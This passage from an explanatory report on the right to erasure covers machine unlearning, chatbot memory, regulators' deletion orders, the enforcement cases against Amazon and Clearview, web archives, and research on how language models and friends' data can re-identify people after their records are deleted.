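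In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works and reached a similar judgment about the field. They found that many methods forget only "shallowly", meaning that the knowledge returns after small changes to the weights. In one test on an image classifier, two of three approximate methods produced models that differed clearly from a retrained one once such changes had begun, while further training on the remaining data performed well. They also proved the first limit on how much knowledge can return when the weights move by a given amount. The proof covers only methods that already have an (ε, δ) guarantee, which excludes most of those used on language models. Still, it shows that a company could one day promise lasting forgetting and an expert could check that promise.

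For Hanna, the risk depends on who has the model's weights. A ChatGPT user can reword a question but can't retrain or compress the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain or compress it, and can also go back to the version from before the unlearning.

### What a chatbot remembers about its user

Pandya's *Delete Means Delete?* distinguishes three places where an AI system holds personal information: the training records, the chats and saved memories, and the patterns in the model. Companies can generally delete the first two in the ordinary way. Clearing a chatbot's memory is still difficult because chatbots, and especially agents that carry out tasks for their users, keep making new copies.

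Suppose Hanna mentions her numb hand to an assistant that can use her calendar.

| Where the fact ends up | How to remove it | How it can come back |
|---|---|---|
| The chat | Hanna deletes the chat | The assistant quotes it in a later chat |
| A saved memory, "prefers dictation because of her hand" | Hanna deletes the memory separately | The assistant saves it again from the old chat |
| A search index of her chats | The company removes the entry | The company rebuilds the index from an old copy |
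| A calendar entry for a doctor's appointment | Hanna deletes it in the calendar | The assistant reads a copy in her email |
| The weights, if the company trained on the chat | Retraining or unlearning | Indirect questions, more training or compression |

ChatGPT works this way for the first two rows. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so Hanna has to delete both. Xu and colleagues argue that a company should check every place and route in such a list, and check them again after later conversations and updates. They found that testing the model alone can't show that a fact is gone from the rest of the system.

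Hanna can do least about training after it has happened. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it separated chats from user accounts before training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on them. This protects users if someone sees the training data, but makes it hard for the company to find Hanna's chats when she later asks it to erase them. Her best protection is to switch off training before she writes anything. The setting was on by default, and Quebec's regulator found that it should have been off.

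Pandya proposes a standard of "meaningful forgetting". A company would have to stop using the original data for future training, take reasonable steps to reduce the data's influence on existing models, and be open about what remains. Without such a standard, Pandya argues, a company could escape a legal duty by building a system that can't fulfil it. The argument is strong, but "reasonable steps" could easily come to mean a blocklist. A Canadian privacy bill, C-36, would expand deletion rights without settling how they apply to trained models.

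### Orders to delete a whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than any European authority. In several cases it has made companies delete improperly obtained data and the models or algorithms they built with it.

| Company and year | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Collecting Facebook users' data by deception | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
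| Everalbum, 2021 | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face data collected without consent, and the face recognition models built from users' photos |
| WW (Weight Watchers), 2022 | Collecting children's data in a diet app without parental consent | The data and any algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Face recognition that wrongly marked customers as shoplifters | The images and any algorithms built with them |
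| Avast, 2024 | Selling browsing records after promising to protect users from tracking | The records passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and products or algorithms derived from them |

In the Cambridge Analytica case, the company's partner had used people's likes to predict their personalities, the same kind of inference as in the experiments by Kosinski and colleagues. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by the time of the order.

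Deleting the whole model is the only one of these remedies that also removes the general patterns it learned. Once Everalbum had deleted its models, it could no longer use what they had learned from anyone's photos. A competitor could still learn the same patterns from other people's photos, so the deletion order stopped Everalbum from profiting but did not make the inference impossible.

Such orders are rare for several reasons. The FTC has to show that a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and it usually gets deletion through a settlement. It chooses its own cases, so Hanna could not demand an order even if she lived in the United States. It also has to link particular data to a particular model, which is easier for a face recognition app than for a chatbot trained on much of the web.

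Proportionality is probably the biggest obstacle to ordering the deletion of a large language model. Everalbum's models did one job for one company, but deleting a large language model would affect hundreds of millions of users and also destroy what the model had learned from lawful sources. The FTC does not appear to have ordered such a deletion by December 2026. Opinion 28/2024 accepts that European authorities may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model if milder measures are not enough and the order is proportionate, but none appears to have used this power against a large language model.

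## When a holder refuses or is out of reach

If a company refuses or ignores Hanna's erasure request, she can complain to a supervisory authority, sue the company, or both. These remedies can work against a company that has an office in Europe and has made a mistake she can see. They have so far failed against Clearview AI, an American company that several authorities have ordered to delete pictures of people's faces.

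### A complaint or a lawsuit

A complaint is free, and Hanna can send it to the authority of the country where she lives or works, or where the violation happened. She would probably write to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP can question the company, reprimand it, fine it or order it to erase her data. If the AP doesn't tell her within three months how the case is going, she can take it to court. She can also challenge its final decision there.

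She can't insist on a punishment, though. In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority that finds a violation doesn't have to issue a fine or an order if neither is needed, for example because the company has already fixed the problem.

Some authorities outside Europe can't issue binding orders. After Google refused to follow a delisting recommendation from Canada's federal privacy commissioner, the commissioner had to ask the Federal Court for an order, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*.

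Hanna can also sue without waiting for the AP, and she can do this in the Netherlands even if the company is based in another EU country. After a refusal, Dutch law gives her only six weeks to file. She would have to pay court fees, and probably a lawyer.

### Damages and group claims

The GDPR also entitles people to compensation. Hanna would have to show that the company broke the rules and that this harmed her. The Court of Justice has held that the harm doesn't have to be serious, and that fear or annoyance at losing control of one's data can be enough. But the sums are small, so few people would go to court alone. In November 2024, Germany's highest civil court suggested about €100 for a Facebook user whose details strangers had collected in bulk.

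Group claims spread the cost of suing. Since 2020, Dutch law has let a foundation claim damages for everyone affected by the same violation. Such a claim works better against a company that kept everybody's deleted chats than against one that wrongly refused a single request, because each refusal depends on its own facts.

In Britain, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, 432 current and former police officers sued a pension administrator that had posted their benefit statements to old addresses. The UK Supreme Court's *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026) page listed the case as awaiting judgment in October. The judges have to decide whether such claims must reach a minimum level of seriousness. A minimum would make it hard to claim over records that a company failed to delete, because the person usually can't show that anyone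 has used them yet. The harm from a long-term inference may come ten years later, when it may be impossible to trace to one company's old file.

### A complaint that crosses a border

Suppose the social network has its European headquarters in Dublin. Hanna still complains to the AP, but Ireland's authority leads the case. It investigates and sends a draft decision to the AP and the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the EDPB may settle the dispute with a binding decision, as IAPP's *EU lawmakers announce deal on cross-border GDPR enforcement procedures* explains. If Hanna wins, the Irish authority issues the decision against the company. If she loses, the AP issues the rejection, so that she can appeal in a Dutch court.

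Resolving a complaint can take years. The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR found that the median time to close a complaint ranged from one month to twelve, depending on the country, but those figures include simple domestic cases. noyb's 2024 complaint about ChatGPT took about nine months just to get from Austria to the right unit in Ireland. Holmen's complaint was still pending after 20 months.

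The EU has adopted procedural rules, Regulation 2025/2518, to speed up such cases. The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026 (McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*) but applies only from 2 April 2027 (MLex's *Rules to speed up cross-border enforcement of EU's GDPR data law*, 2025). It covers cross-border complaints lodged after that date, but not domestic ones (Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*). If Hanna complained about the network today, the old procedure would apply however long her case took.

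Until now, authorities have disagreed about what a valid complaint must contain. The regulation sets common criteria for complaints, and deadlines that vary with the complexity of the case (MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*). An investigation should normally take no more than 15 months, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Fifteen months is still a long time for a dispute over old posts, but the GDPR itself sets no limit on investigations.

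The regulation also lets authorities close a complaint early if the company has fixed the problem and the complainant doesn't object. Hanna might get her posts erased within weeks that way, but the company would learn that it can ignore requests until somebody complains and then comply without penalty.

### What complaints lead to

According to the EDPB, the public register of cross-border decisions contains more than 500 final decisions on the right to erasure, more than on any other topic. Erasure accounts for about 19% of all complaints in the Netherlands and Luxembourg, about 15% in Denmark and about 5% in Spain.

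No Europe-wide figure seems to exist for the share of erasure complaints that end in an order or a fine. Across all kinds of data protection cases, noyb calculated that 1.3% ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, and only 0.03% in the Netherlands. In its review, the Commission counted about 6,680 fines in the GDPR's first six years, while authorities received more than 100,000 complaints a year, or roughly one fine for every 90 complaints (1.1%). Some of those fines came from investigations that didn't start with a complaint, so the share of complaints that led to a fine is probably lower.

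Authorities that issue few fines may have reasons other than leniency. Ireland's authority told the EDPB that it resolved most erasure complaints through a settlement between the person and the company. A person who gets her data erased this way may not care whether the company pays a fine, although settlements give other companies little reason to improve. Another authority found that in most of the complaints it received, the company was entitled to keep the data.

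Authorities are also small compared with the companies they supervise. Ireland's authority leads most cases about the big American technology companies and had about 250 employees at the end of 2024.

### Fines for failing to erase

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines over erasure are usually far smaller. The EDPB reports that Finland's data protection authority fined a parking enforcement company €75,000 for failings that included not deleting data it no longer needed. A court reduced the fine to €70,000, and the Supreme Administrative Court refused to hear a further appeal. The Dutch authority found that a recruitment company had ignored removal requests and had no procedure for them. It fined the company €6,000, which may well be less than a proper procedure would have cost.

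In 2022, Spain's data protection authority fined Google €10 million, one of the largest fines involving erasure, for making erasure difficult and for passing people's removal requests to Lumen, an American project that collects such requests in a public database.

### The Alexa recordings that Amazon kept

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, records what people say to it. In May 2023, the FTC and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. When a parent did ask, Amazon deleted the audio but often kept a written transcript. It also told Alexa users they could delete their location data, but kept copies in other storage.

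A transcript is nearly as useful as the audio for drawing conclusions about a child, and it is much easier to search. The FTC argued that Amazon had a motive for keeping the children's data because children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for training Alexa.

Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so this came to about $31 per child. The settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and to tell users about the case. It also barred the company from using voice or location data to create or improve products after someone had asked for it to be deleted. It did not require Amazon to delete Alexa's existing speech models.

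The case relied on a US law that protects children under 13 and on Amazon's false statements to its users. The United States has no general federal right to erasure, so an adult might have had no case against a company that kept their recordings without having promised to delete them.

### Penalties for data brokers in California

Under California's Delete Act, a data broker faces a penalty of $200 a day for each deletion request it fails to carry out. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could owe $6 million. Failing to register costs another $200 a day. Only the state can collect these penalties. A California resident can report a broker to CalPrivacy but can't sue it under the Delete Act.

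CalPrivacy has mostly pursued brokers that failed to register, which is easy to prove because a company is either in the registry or not. In February 2025, Background Alert agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay $50,000. It had advertised how much "scary" information customers could dig up, and it built some of its profiles by drawing inferences from public records. In January 2026, the agency announced a $45,000 fine for Datamasters, which had sold lists of people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. Datamasters also had to stop selling Californians' data.

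*California takes historic action against data brokers* (California Governor's Office, 2026) reports two more decisions, which the state announced in August 2026. LocateSmarter, an Iowa broker, registered late and demanded the last four digits of people's Social Security numbers before letting them opt out of the sale of their data. It must pay a fine and change its practices. Cybba missed the 2025 registration deadline. California has now taken more than a dozen actions against brokers.

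None of these cases concerns a broker that received a request through the state's single deletion website and failed to delete the data. Brokers didn't have to process those requests until 1 August, so it is too early to expect such a case. Such failures are also much harder to find than a missing registration. From 2028, every broker must have an independent audit every three years and give the report to CalPrivacy on request. Unlike an ordinary person, an auditor can look inside a broker's databases. But the broker chooses and pays the auditor, and a broker that never registers probably won't hire one.

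### Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs of people from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The American judge Hamilton (2026) noted in *In re Clearview AI* that these results can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics and religion. Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb.

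Any right to erase is hard to use against the company, because Hanna never dealt with it and a photo of her from a charity run could be in its database without her knowing. The photo was harmless when she posted it, and became a way to identify her only when someone built a search engine for faces.

Clearview has no office in the EU, so no single authority leads the case and each country has had to act on its own. The table is based mainly on Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

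| Country | What the authority decided | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| France | Stop and delete within two months (December 2021), then two penalties for not obeying | €20 million and €5.2 million |
| Italy | Processing unlawful (February 2022) | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | Stop and delete UK residents' data (May 2022) | £7.55 million |
| Greece | Stop and delete data of people in Greece (July 2022) | €20 million |
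| Austria | Erase one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative (May 2023) | None |
| Netherlands | Four orders to end the violations, with further penalties for disobeying (May 2024) | €30.5 million |

The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) describes the Austrian order, and its *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* describes the Dutch orders.

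The EU fines total €95.7 million. Clearview has not paid them, according to noyb (The Star, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*, 2025). No European authority appears to have confirmed that the company deleted anything. When France fined the company in 2022, Clearview's chief executive argued that EU privacy rules did not apply to it and that it had no customers or offices in France (Fortune, 2024). Tech Monitor reported that Clearview later called the Dutch decision "unenforceable".

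The company may be right about that in practice. A European authority can't seize money that a company doesn't keep in Europe, and American courts generally don't collect fines for foreign governments. Its legal position is weaker, because the GDPR covers a company outside Europe if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe, whether or not it has clients there.

Clearview did challenge the British decision, and a tribunal sided with it in October 2023 because its customers were foreign law enforcement and government agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal largely reversed this. It found that Clearview's processing related to the monitoring of UK residents and that serving foreign agencies did not exempt the company, according to the regulator's own summary, the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

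The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers and, if so, whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign states (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Only the states themselves can claim such protection, according to Privacy International. Clearview argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

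Deleting photos of everyone who lives in one country is technically hard, because Clearview collects photos without regard to where the people in them live. Hanna's charity-run photo, for example, may not show that she is Dutch. Deleting one person's photos is much easier, because Clearview could search its database for her face, as it does for its customers. But she would have to give it a picture first, and it would have to keep the numbers describing her face to recognise new photos of her.

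Illinois has a strict law on biometric data. Under a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, Clearview lets residents of the state upload a photo to have their faces blocked from its search results. This blocking is closer to delisting than to erasure.

Clearview's promises in Illinois hurt its case in Canada. Before the 2022 settlement, it had agreed during a lawsuit in Illinois to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of them. When British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked about these measures, Clearview said it could not do the same for people in the province but didn't explain why. Partly for that reason, the commissioner ordered it in December 2021 to make its best efforts to delete face data collected from people there without their consent. The province's Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026. Writing for the court in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British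 Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, Iyer (2026) found that collecting faces from people in the province gave Clearview a sufficient connection to it, even after the company had stopped doing business there. In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal, according to the docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026), and the court does not seem to have decided yet.

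Americans have not obtained a general deletion either. To settle a nationwide class action, Clearview agreed to give the people in its database a payment equivalent to 23% of the company, because it couldn't afford a large sum in cash. It accepted no new limits on its business. In July 2026, a federal appeals court cancelled the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people due the smallest shares. The court did not consider the lack of a deletion order a problem in itself. Hamilton wrote that Clearview was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that a trial might have used up its money before it paid anyone.

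noyb has therefore tried criminal law. In October 2025, it filed a complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors, because Austria treats some violations of data protection law as crimes. A conviction could mean prison for the managers, and they would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would examine whether it could fine them personally. Neither step has led to a publicly known result.

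### How much stronger enforcement could fix

Supporters of stronger enforcement can point out that many failures are ordinary. Controllers miss deadlines, misread the exceptions or have no procedure. Fixing these failures doesn't require new technology, and some companies improve when outsiders ask questions. More than ten brokers removed the code that hid their deletion pages after journalists asked about it. More staff, faster decisions and fines larger than the cost of compliance would probably correct most of these failures.

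Sceptics reply that authorities mostly act on complaints, and people can complain only about what they notice. A parent who saw that a recording had disappeared from the Alexa app had no reason to suspect that a transcript remained. Sun and colleagues counted only the false confirmations of erasure that came to light. This is a good argument against relying on complaints, but hidden failures can still be discovered. American officials found out about the transcripts, and an authority that regularly inspected databases and backups would find more, though it could still miss a secret copy.

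Foreign companies are the harder problem, because an authority may have no power over them however well it investigates. It can put pressure on their customers instead. Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they may not use it. This makes it less likely that a police officer in Utrecht will run Hanna's picture through the database, but it doesn't stop an agency in another country from doing so. A face also remains useful as evidence for an unusually long time. Clearview stores face data indefinitely, so a photo that Hanna deleted from her own page years ago could still help to identify her in a picture taken in 2035.

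## What can still be inferred after the records are erased

Suppose every company Hanna writes to deletes everything it has about her, including the backups and the labels. Someone may still be able to work out that she has a nerve condition. Strangers may have copied her comments years ago, she may have other accounts, and her friends and relatives write about their own lives. Experiments suggest that people are considerably harder to identify when much less is recorded about them, but erasing Hanna's records doesn't change what other people's records reveal about her.

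### Copies made before the deletion

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, saves dated copies of web pages. If it saved a page of Hanna's film comments in 2019, that copy stays online after the forum deletes the original. She would have to ask the Archive separately to remove it, and an archive has a better legal argument for refusing than a shop does.

The Internet Archive is now saving less news. According to a June 2026 article on Techdirt's *internet archive* page, more than 340 local news sites in the United States limit its access, and big publishers began doing so because they feared AI companies would take their articles from it. Fewer people will have to worry about archived copies of future articles, but historians will lose part of the record. Blocking new copies doesn't by itself remove the old ones.

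Common Crawl, another American non-profit, matters more for inference because it gives away web pages in bulk. Tobitt (2026) reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* that Common Crawl has copied billions of pages a month since 2008 and that developers have widely used its archive to train major AI models.

In July 2023, *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles, and in November it said it was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Two years later, Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* found many of the articles still in the archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The *Times* then said it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them and was still working on the rest.

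In *Setting the Record Straight*, published the same day as the investigation, Common Crawl's director denied that the organisation had lied to publishers and said nobody there had ever claimed that removal was instantaneous or complete (Skrenta, 2025). Common Crawl stores pages in a format that it can't edit without damaging the files. When it accepts a removal request, it leaves the page out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. A search that finds "no captures" of a page therefore doesn't prove that the page is gone from the archive.

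This is closer to delisting than to erasure. It stops people who look up an address, but an AI developer can download the whole archive without using the search tools. It is also hard to reconcile with the newspaper's belief that most of its articles had been deleted, unless Common Crawl withdrew entire files. Tobitt reports that in June 2026, lawyers for a trade body of American publishers told Common Crawl to remove its members' material and questioned whether it carries out such requests.

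An individual is in a weaker position than a newspaper. Common Crawl (2025) publishes a list of the legal opt-out requests it has received, because many users of its data didn't know about them. The list is organised by website, so it could include the film forum, but it has no entry for Hanna herself. Developers who downloaded the archive earlier may never look at the list.

The research on identifying people from their posts relied on copies of this kind. For one of their tests, Lermen and colleagues took comments posted on Reddit, a large discussion site, from bulk files that anyone can download elsewhere. Their software skipped comments marked as deleted, but removing a comment protected a user from this test only if they did so before someone made the file, because the file kept the text of comments removed later.

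Lermen and colleagues consider restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence for platforms. They suggest limiting how quickly anyone can download users' posts, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports. These measures would reduce future copying, but nobody can recall files already downloaded.

### The arithmetic of many copies

Even a reliable deletion process often leaves some data behind when many organisations hold the same record. Suppose ten companies hold Hanna's location history, and each independently has a 90% chance of deleting it properly. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

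| Number of holders | All copies gone if each holder succeeds 90% of the time | All copies gone if each holder succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% |

A hundred holders is realistic, since most users of California's deletion website had information deleted by at least that many brokers. Even with only ten holders, each would have to delete the records about 99.5% of the time for a 95% chance that all ten do.

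Real failures are not independent. The ten companies will probably all fail to find Hanna if they bought the same file with her name misspelled, and will probably all succeed if they have her correct email address. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, 90% of people have no surviving copy and 10% have ten. The average is still one surviving copy per person, the same as when failures are independent.

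The calculation also includes only holders who receive a request. If someone copied the forum in 2019 and never told anyone, Hanna wouldn't know to ask them to delete her comments, and one such holder reduces the chance of erasing every copy on request to zero.

Incomplete erasure can still help a lot. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of leaking its data in a given year. Reducing the number of companies that hold the data from ten to one lowers the chance of at least one leak that year from about 18% to 2%. Erasure also helps Hanna if the surviving copy is in a forgotten file that nobody connects with her. It helps her much less if that copy is in a public archive, because anyone can read it there.

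### Linking an old account to a new one

Suppose Hanna deletes her forum account in 2026 and opens another in 2027 under a new nickname. She still lives in Utrecht, has the same job and likes the same films. If a copy of her old comments survives, someone who links the two accounts can combine those ten years of comments with her new ones. Anyone who then finds her real name through one account knows she wrote the comments on both.

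Lermen and colleagues tested how often a language model can make such links, and reported the results as recall and precision. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the method correctly identified. Precision is the share of its guesses that were right. Their AI agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and got 25 wrong, giving a recall of 67% and a precision of 90% (226 of 251 guesses).

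An attacker can usually trade recall for precision, or the reverse. A stalker who wants to be certain can set the software to return only high-confidence inferences, which raises precision but lowers recall. An advertiser may accept more mistakes to reach more people.

The closest test to Hanna's situation used Reddit users who had been active for at least three years. Lermen and colleagues split each person's history in two and removed a year of comments from the middle, so that the software couldn't match the halves by remarks about the same news. Each half had at least 100 comments. The software then had to find the later halves of 5,000 histories among 10,000 candidates.

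The newer method summarised each half, searched for similar summaries, had a language model choose the most likely match, and ranked the matches by plausibility. The older method, based on 2008 research on film ratings, compared only the Reddit communities a person had posted in.

| Precision | Histories linked by the older method | Histories linked with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 67.3% |
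| 98% | 0.2% | 47.6% |
| 99% | 0.2% | 38.4% |

The language models linked more than a third of the histories at 99% precision, so a new nickname and a year of silence would not reliably separate Hanna from her old comments.

### Why the real figures may differ

Recall is probably lower for people who are careful not to be identified. The two halves of a Reddit history came from one account, whose owner had no reason to write differently in the second half, and the Hacker News users weren't trying to hide either. Someone who opens a new account to escape an old one may avoid certain subjects or reveal less about themselves.

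Results from smaller groups vary a lot. The agent identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life on Reddit, but only 9 of 36 who discussed careers in software. Lermen and colleagues suggest that the career posts were too generic once they had removed the direct identifiers. They also tested the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted to protect the participants' privacy. It appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists who described their past research. The scientists hadn't linked the interviews to their names, which makes the test more realistic, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether each match was right.

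Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real attacks better than recall does, since a well-calibrated method has no reason to make more mistakes about ordinary people. But precision also depends on how many people have a match to find. In the main tests everyone had one, whereas most real forum users may have no second account in the attacker's data. The paper gives a formula for this:

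precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. T is the share of those accounts that the method links correctly, and W is the share it links to the wrong person. F is the share of accounts without a match that the method links to somebody.

A method might link 40% of the accounts that have a match to the right one (T), link 0.4% of them to the wrong one (W), and falsely link 0.4% of the accounts that have no match (F). If every account has a match, 99% of the method's guesses are right. If only one account in a hundred has a match, just 50% of the same method's guesses are right. Wrong guesses can also harm people. If the software attributes a stranger's comments about an illness to Hanna, erasing her own records won't help, because the comments aren't among them.

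An attacker can respond by accepting only the matches the method is most confident in. Lermen and colleagues calculated that a simpler version of their method would still link about 9% of the people who have a match, with 90% of its links correct, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate assumes that the method wrongly links only about one in a million accounts that have no match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such accounts, which is too few to show that the error rate is that low, even if none were wrongly linked.

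The number of candidates matters as well. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. They fitted a straight line to these and other results:

recall (in %) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Recall falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in candidates, so the line gives about 45% for a million. A similar calculation for the split Reddit histories gives about 35%. But the Reddit line is based on only three candidate pool sizes, the largest of which was 10,000, and it may not stay straight over a further hundredfold increase. Lermen and colleagues call it a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error. Still, it suggests that being among many candidates protects people less than they might expect, since a hundred times more candidates would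 reduce recall by far less than a factor of a hundred.

Better models will probably raise the figures. The tests used models from late 2025, and in one test, letting the same model reason for longer doubled recall at 99% precision, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Anyone who has kept a copy of Hanna's comments can run each new model on that copy.

### A thinner record does protect

The best evidence in favour of deletion comes from a test by Lermen and colleagues on 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in 2024 both in a large film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts, reduced each account to a list of film reviews, and used software to try to match them. The software had no other details, such as the user's town or job.

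| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

People who had discussed at least ten of the same films in both places were about 15 times as likely to be matched as people who had discussed only one. Suppose Hanna has written about twelve films under both her old nickname and her new one. If she deletes her old comments on nine, and no copy survives, the two accounts have only three films in common. People with that few in common were matched 8.4% of the time. She needs to delete comments from only one account, because the software can't compare a film that appears in just one of them.

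The table compares different people, so it doesn't prove that someone who deletes comments is as well protected as someone who never wrote them. People who discuss many films probably also write longer reviews, which would also make them easier to match. Still, deleting whole comments removes the extra text along with the film titles. The test covered only films, and a single comment that names a rare job in a small town could identify Hanna even if she has written little else.

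This result is more encouraging than that of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which a language model still guessed most people's age or sex correctly without the posts it had first relied on. One surviving clue may be enough to guess that a writer is a woman, but picking her out of 9,781 people takes several clues that together fit only her. Deletion therefore probably works better against identification than against guesses about broad traits. This helps people with pseudonymous accounts, because a stranger who guesses that the writer is ill can do little with the guess until they know who the writer is.

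### What friends reveal

Hanna's brother never joined a social network, but the company that runs it may know a good deal about him. Hanna and several of his friends let its app read the contacts on their phones. The company can see that his email address appears in all these lists but belongs to no account. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) uses the term "full shadow profile" for a file on a non-user that the company fills in from what it knows about the people around him.

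Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012), in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, showed that the contacts of a social network's members reveal many of the relationships between non-members. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, used data from the defunct social network Friendster to show that the site could have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people who hadn't joined yet. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contacts, and each of these changes strengthened the effect of the other.

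In *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*, Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise on a network that was still running. They picked Twitter users at random and tried to work out where each had lived, using only friends who had joined earlier and had installed the phone app. They guessed that each person lived in the city where most of those friends lived.

Half of the guesses were within 68.7 kilometres of the right place. When the researchers used random Twitter users in place of friends, that distance was about 6,309 kilometres. The guessed city was correct 32% of the time. For someone in Utrecht, an error of 68.7 kilometres could place them in Amsterdam, Rotterdam or The Hague, so the typical guess is a better guide to the region than to the town. Guesses were more accurate for people with more Twitter friends.

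The test was in one way easier than the task a company would face. Garcia and colleagues had no access to the contact lists, so they counted as each user's friends the people that user later mentioned at least four times on Twitter. A real non-user makes no such mentions, and an address book also includes people such as plumbers and former colleagues. But Twitter had the actual lists and could have used a better method than counting cities.

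These studies show what a network could do, but they don't show that any network did it, as Garcia pointed out in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*. Companies have certainly collected the data needed to do it. In 2013, a bug at Facebook exposed contact details that some users had never given the company. Facebook had them because other people had uploaded their address books.

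### Predicting a person from other people's posts

Friends' posts also contain information about how a person writes and what interests them. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) analyzes about 31 million posts by 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. It uses information theory to estimate how often the best possible program could guess a person's next word, given certain earlier posts, without building such a program.

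The limit on prediction accuracy averaged about 53% with a person's own earlier posts. It was about the same with only the posts of eight or nine of their contacts. Bagrow and colleagues then extrapolated the trend to estimate the limit with many more contacts.

| Posts available | Highest possible share of words predicted |
|---|---|
| Many strangers' posts | 51.2% |
| Many contacts' posts | 60.8% |
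| Many contacts' posts and the person's own | 64.0% |

The second figure is 95% of the third, so Bagrow and colleagues concluded that a platform could keep up to 95% of its predictive accuracy about someone who deletes their account. Much of that accuracy is not specific to the person, because ordinary English and the day's news do much to make the next word predictable. This is why strangers' posts already reach 51.2%. Contacts add 9.6 percentage points beyond strangers, which is still a large share, about three quarters, of the 12.8 points that contacts and the person add together.

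Guessing words is also different from guessing facts. Predicting that Hanna will write "film" after "watched a" reveals nothing about her hand. The result is also an upper limit, and real programs may fall well short of it. Bagrow and colleagues argue, however, that a program that predicts someone's words well could be used to build a profile, for instance by checking how likely they are to say certain things about a political party.

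Friends' posts become a worse substitute for a person's own posts over time. Bagrow and colleagues found that contacts' older posts contained less long-range information about a person than the person's own older posts did. They also noted that friends change what they write once someone has left. If Hanna closes her account in 2026, her friends' posts from 2035 may reveal little about her interests that year. Their posts from 2026 remain, however, and could still reveal what was true of her then.

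### Later evidence

Friends can also give away a person's records directly. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app that read the profiles of its users' friends. *Detrimental network effects in privacy* calculated from the structure of the network that 270,000 installations were enough to reach 68.0 million American profiles, close to the 70.6 million that Facebook later reported. That was almost a third of all American profiles. Each installation exposed about 250 people on average, and hardly any of them could have known whom to ask for deletion. Facebook has since stopped apps from reading friends' profiles in this way, but apps that read a phone's address book still collect data about people who never installed them.

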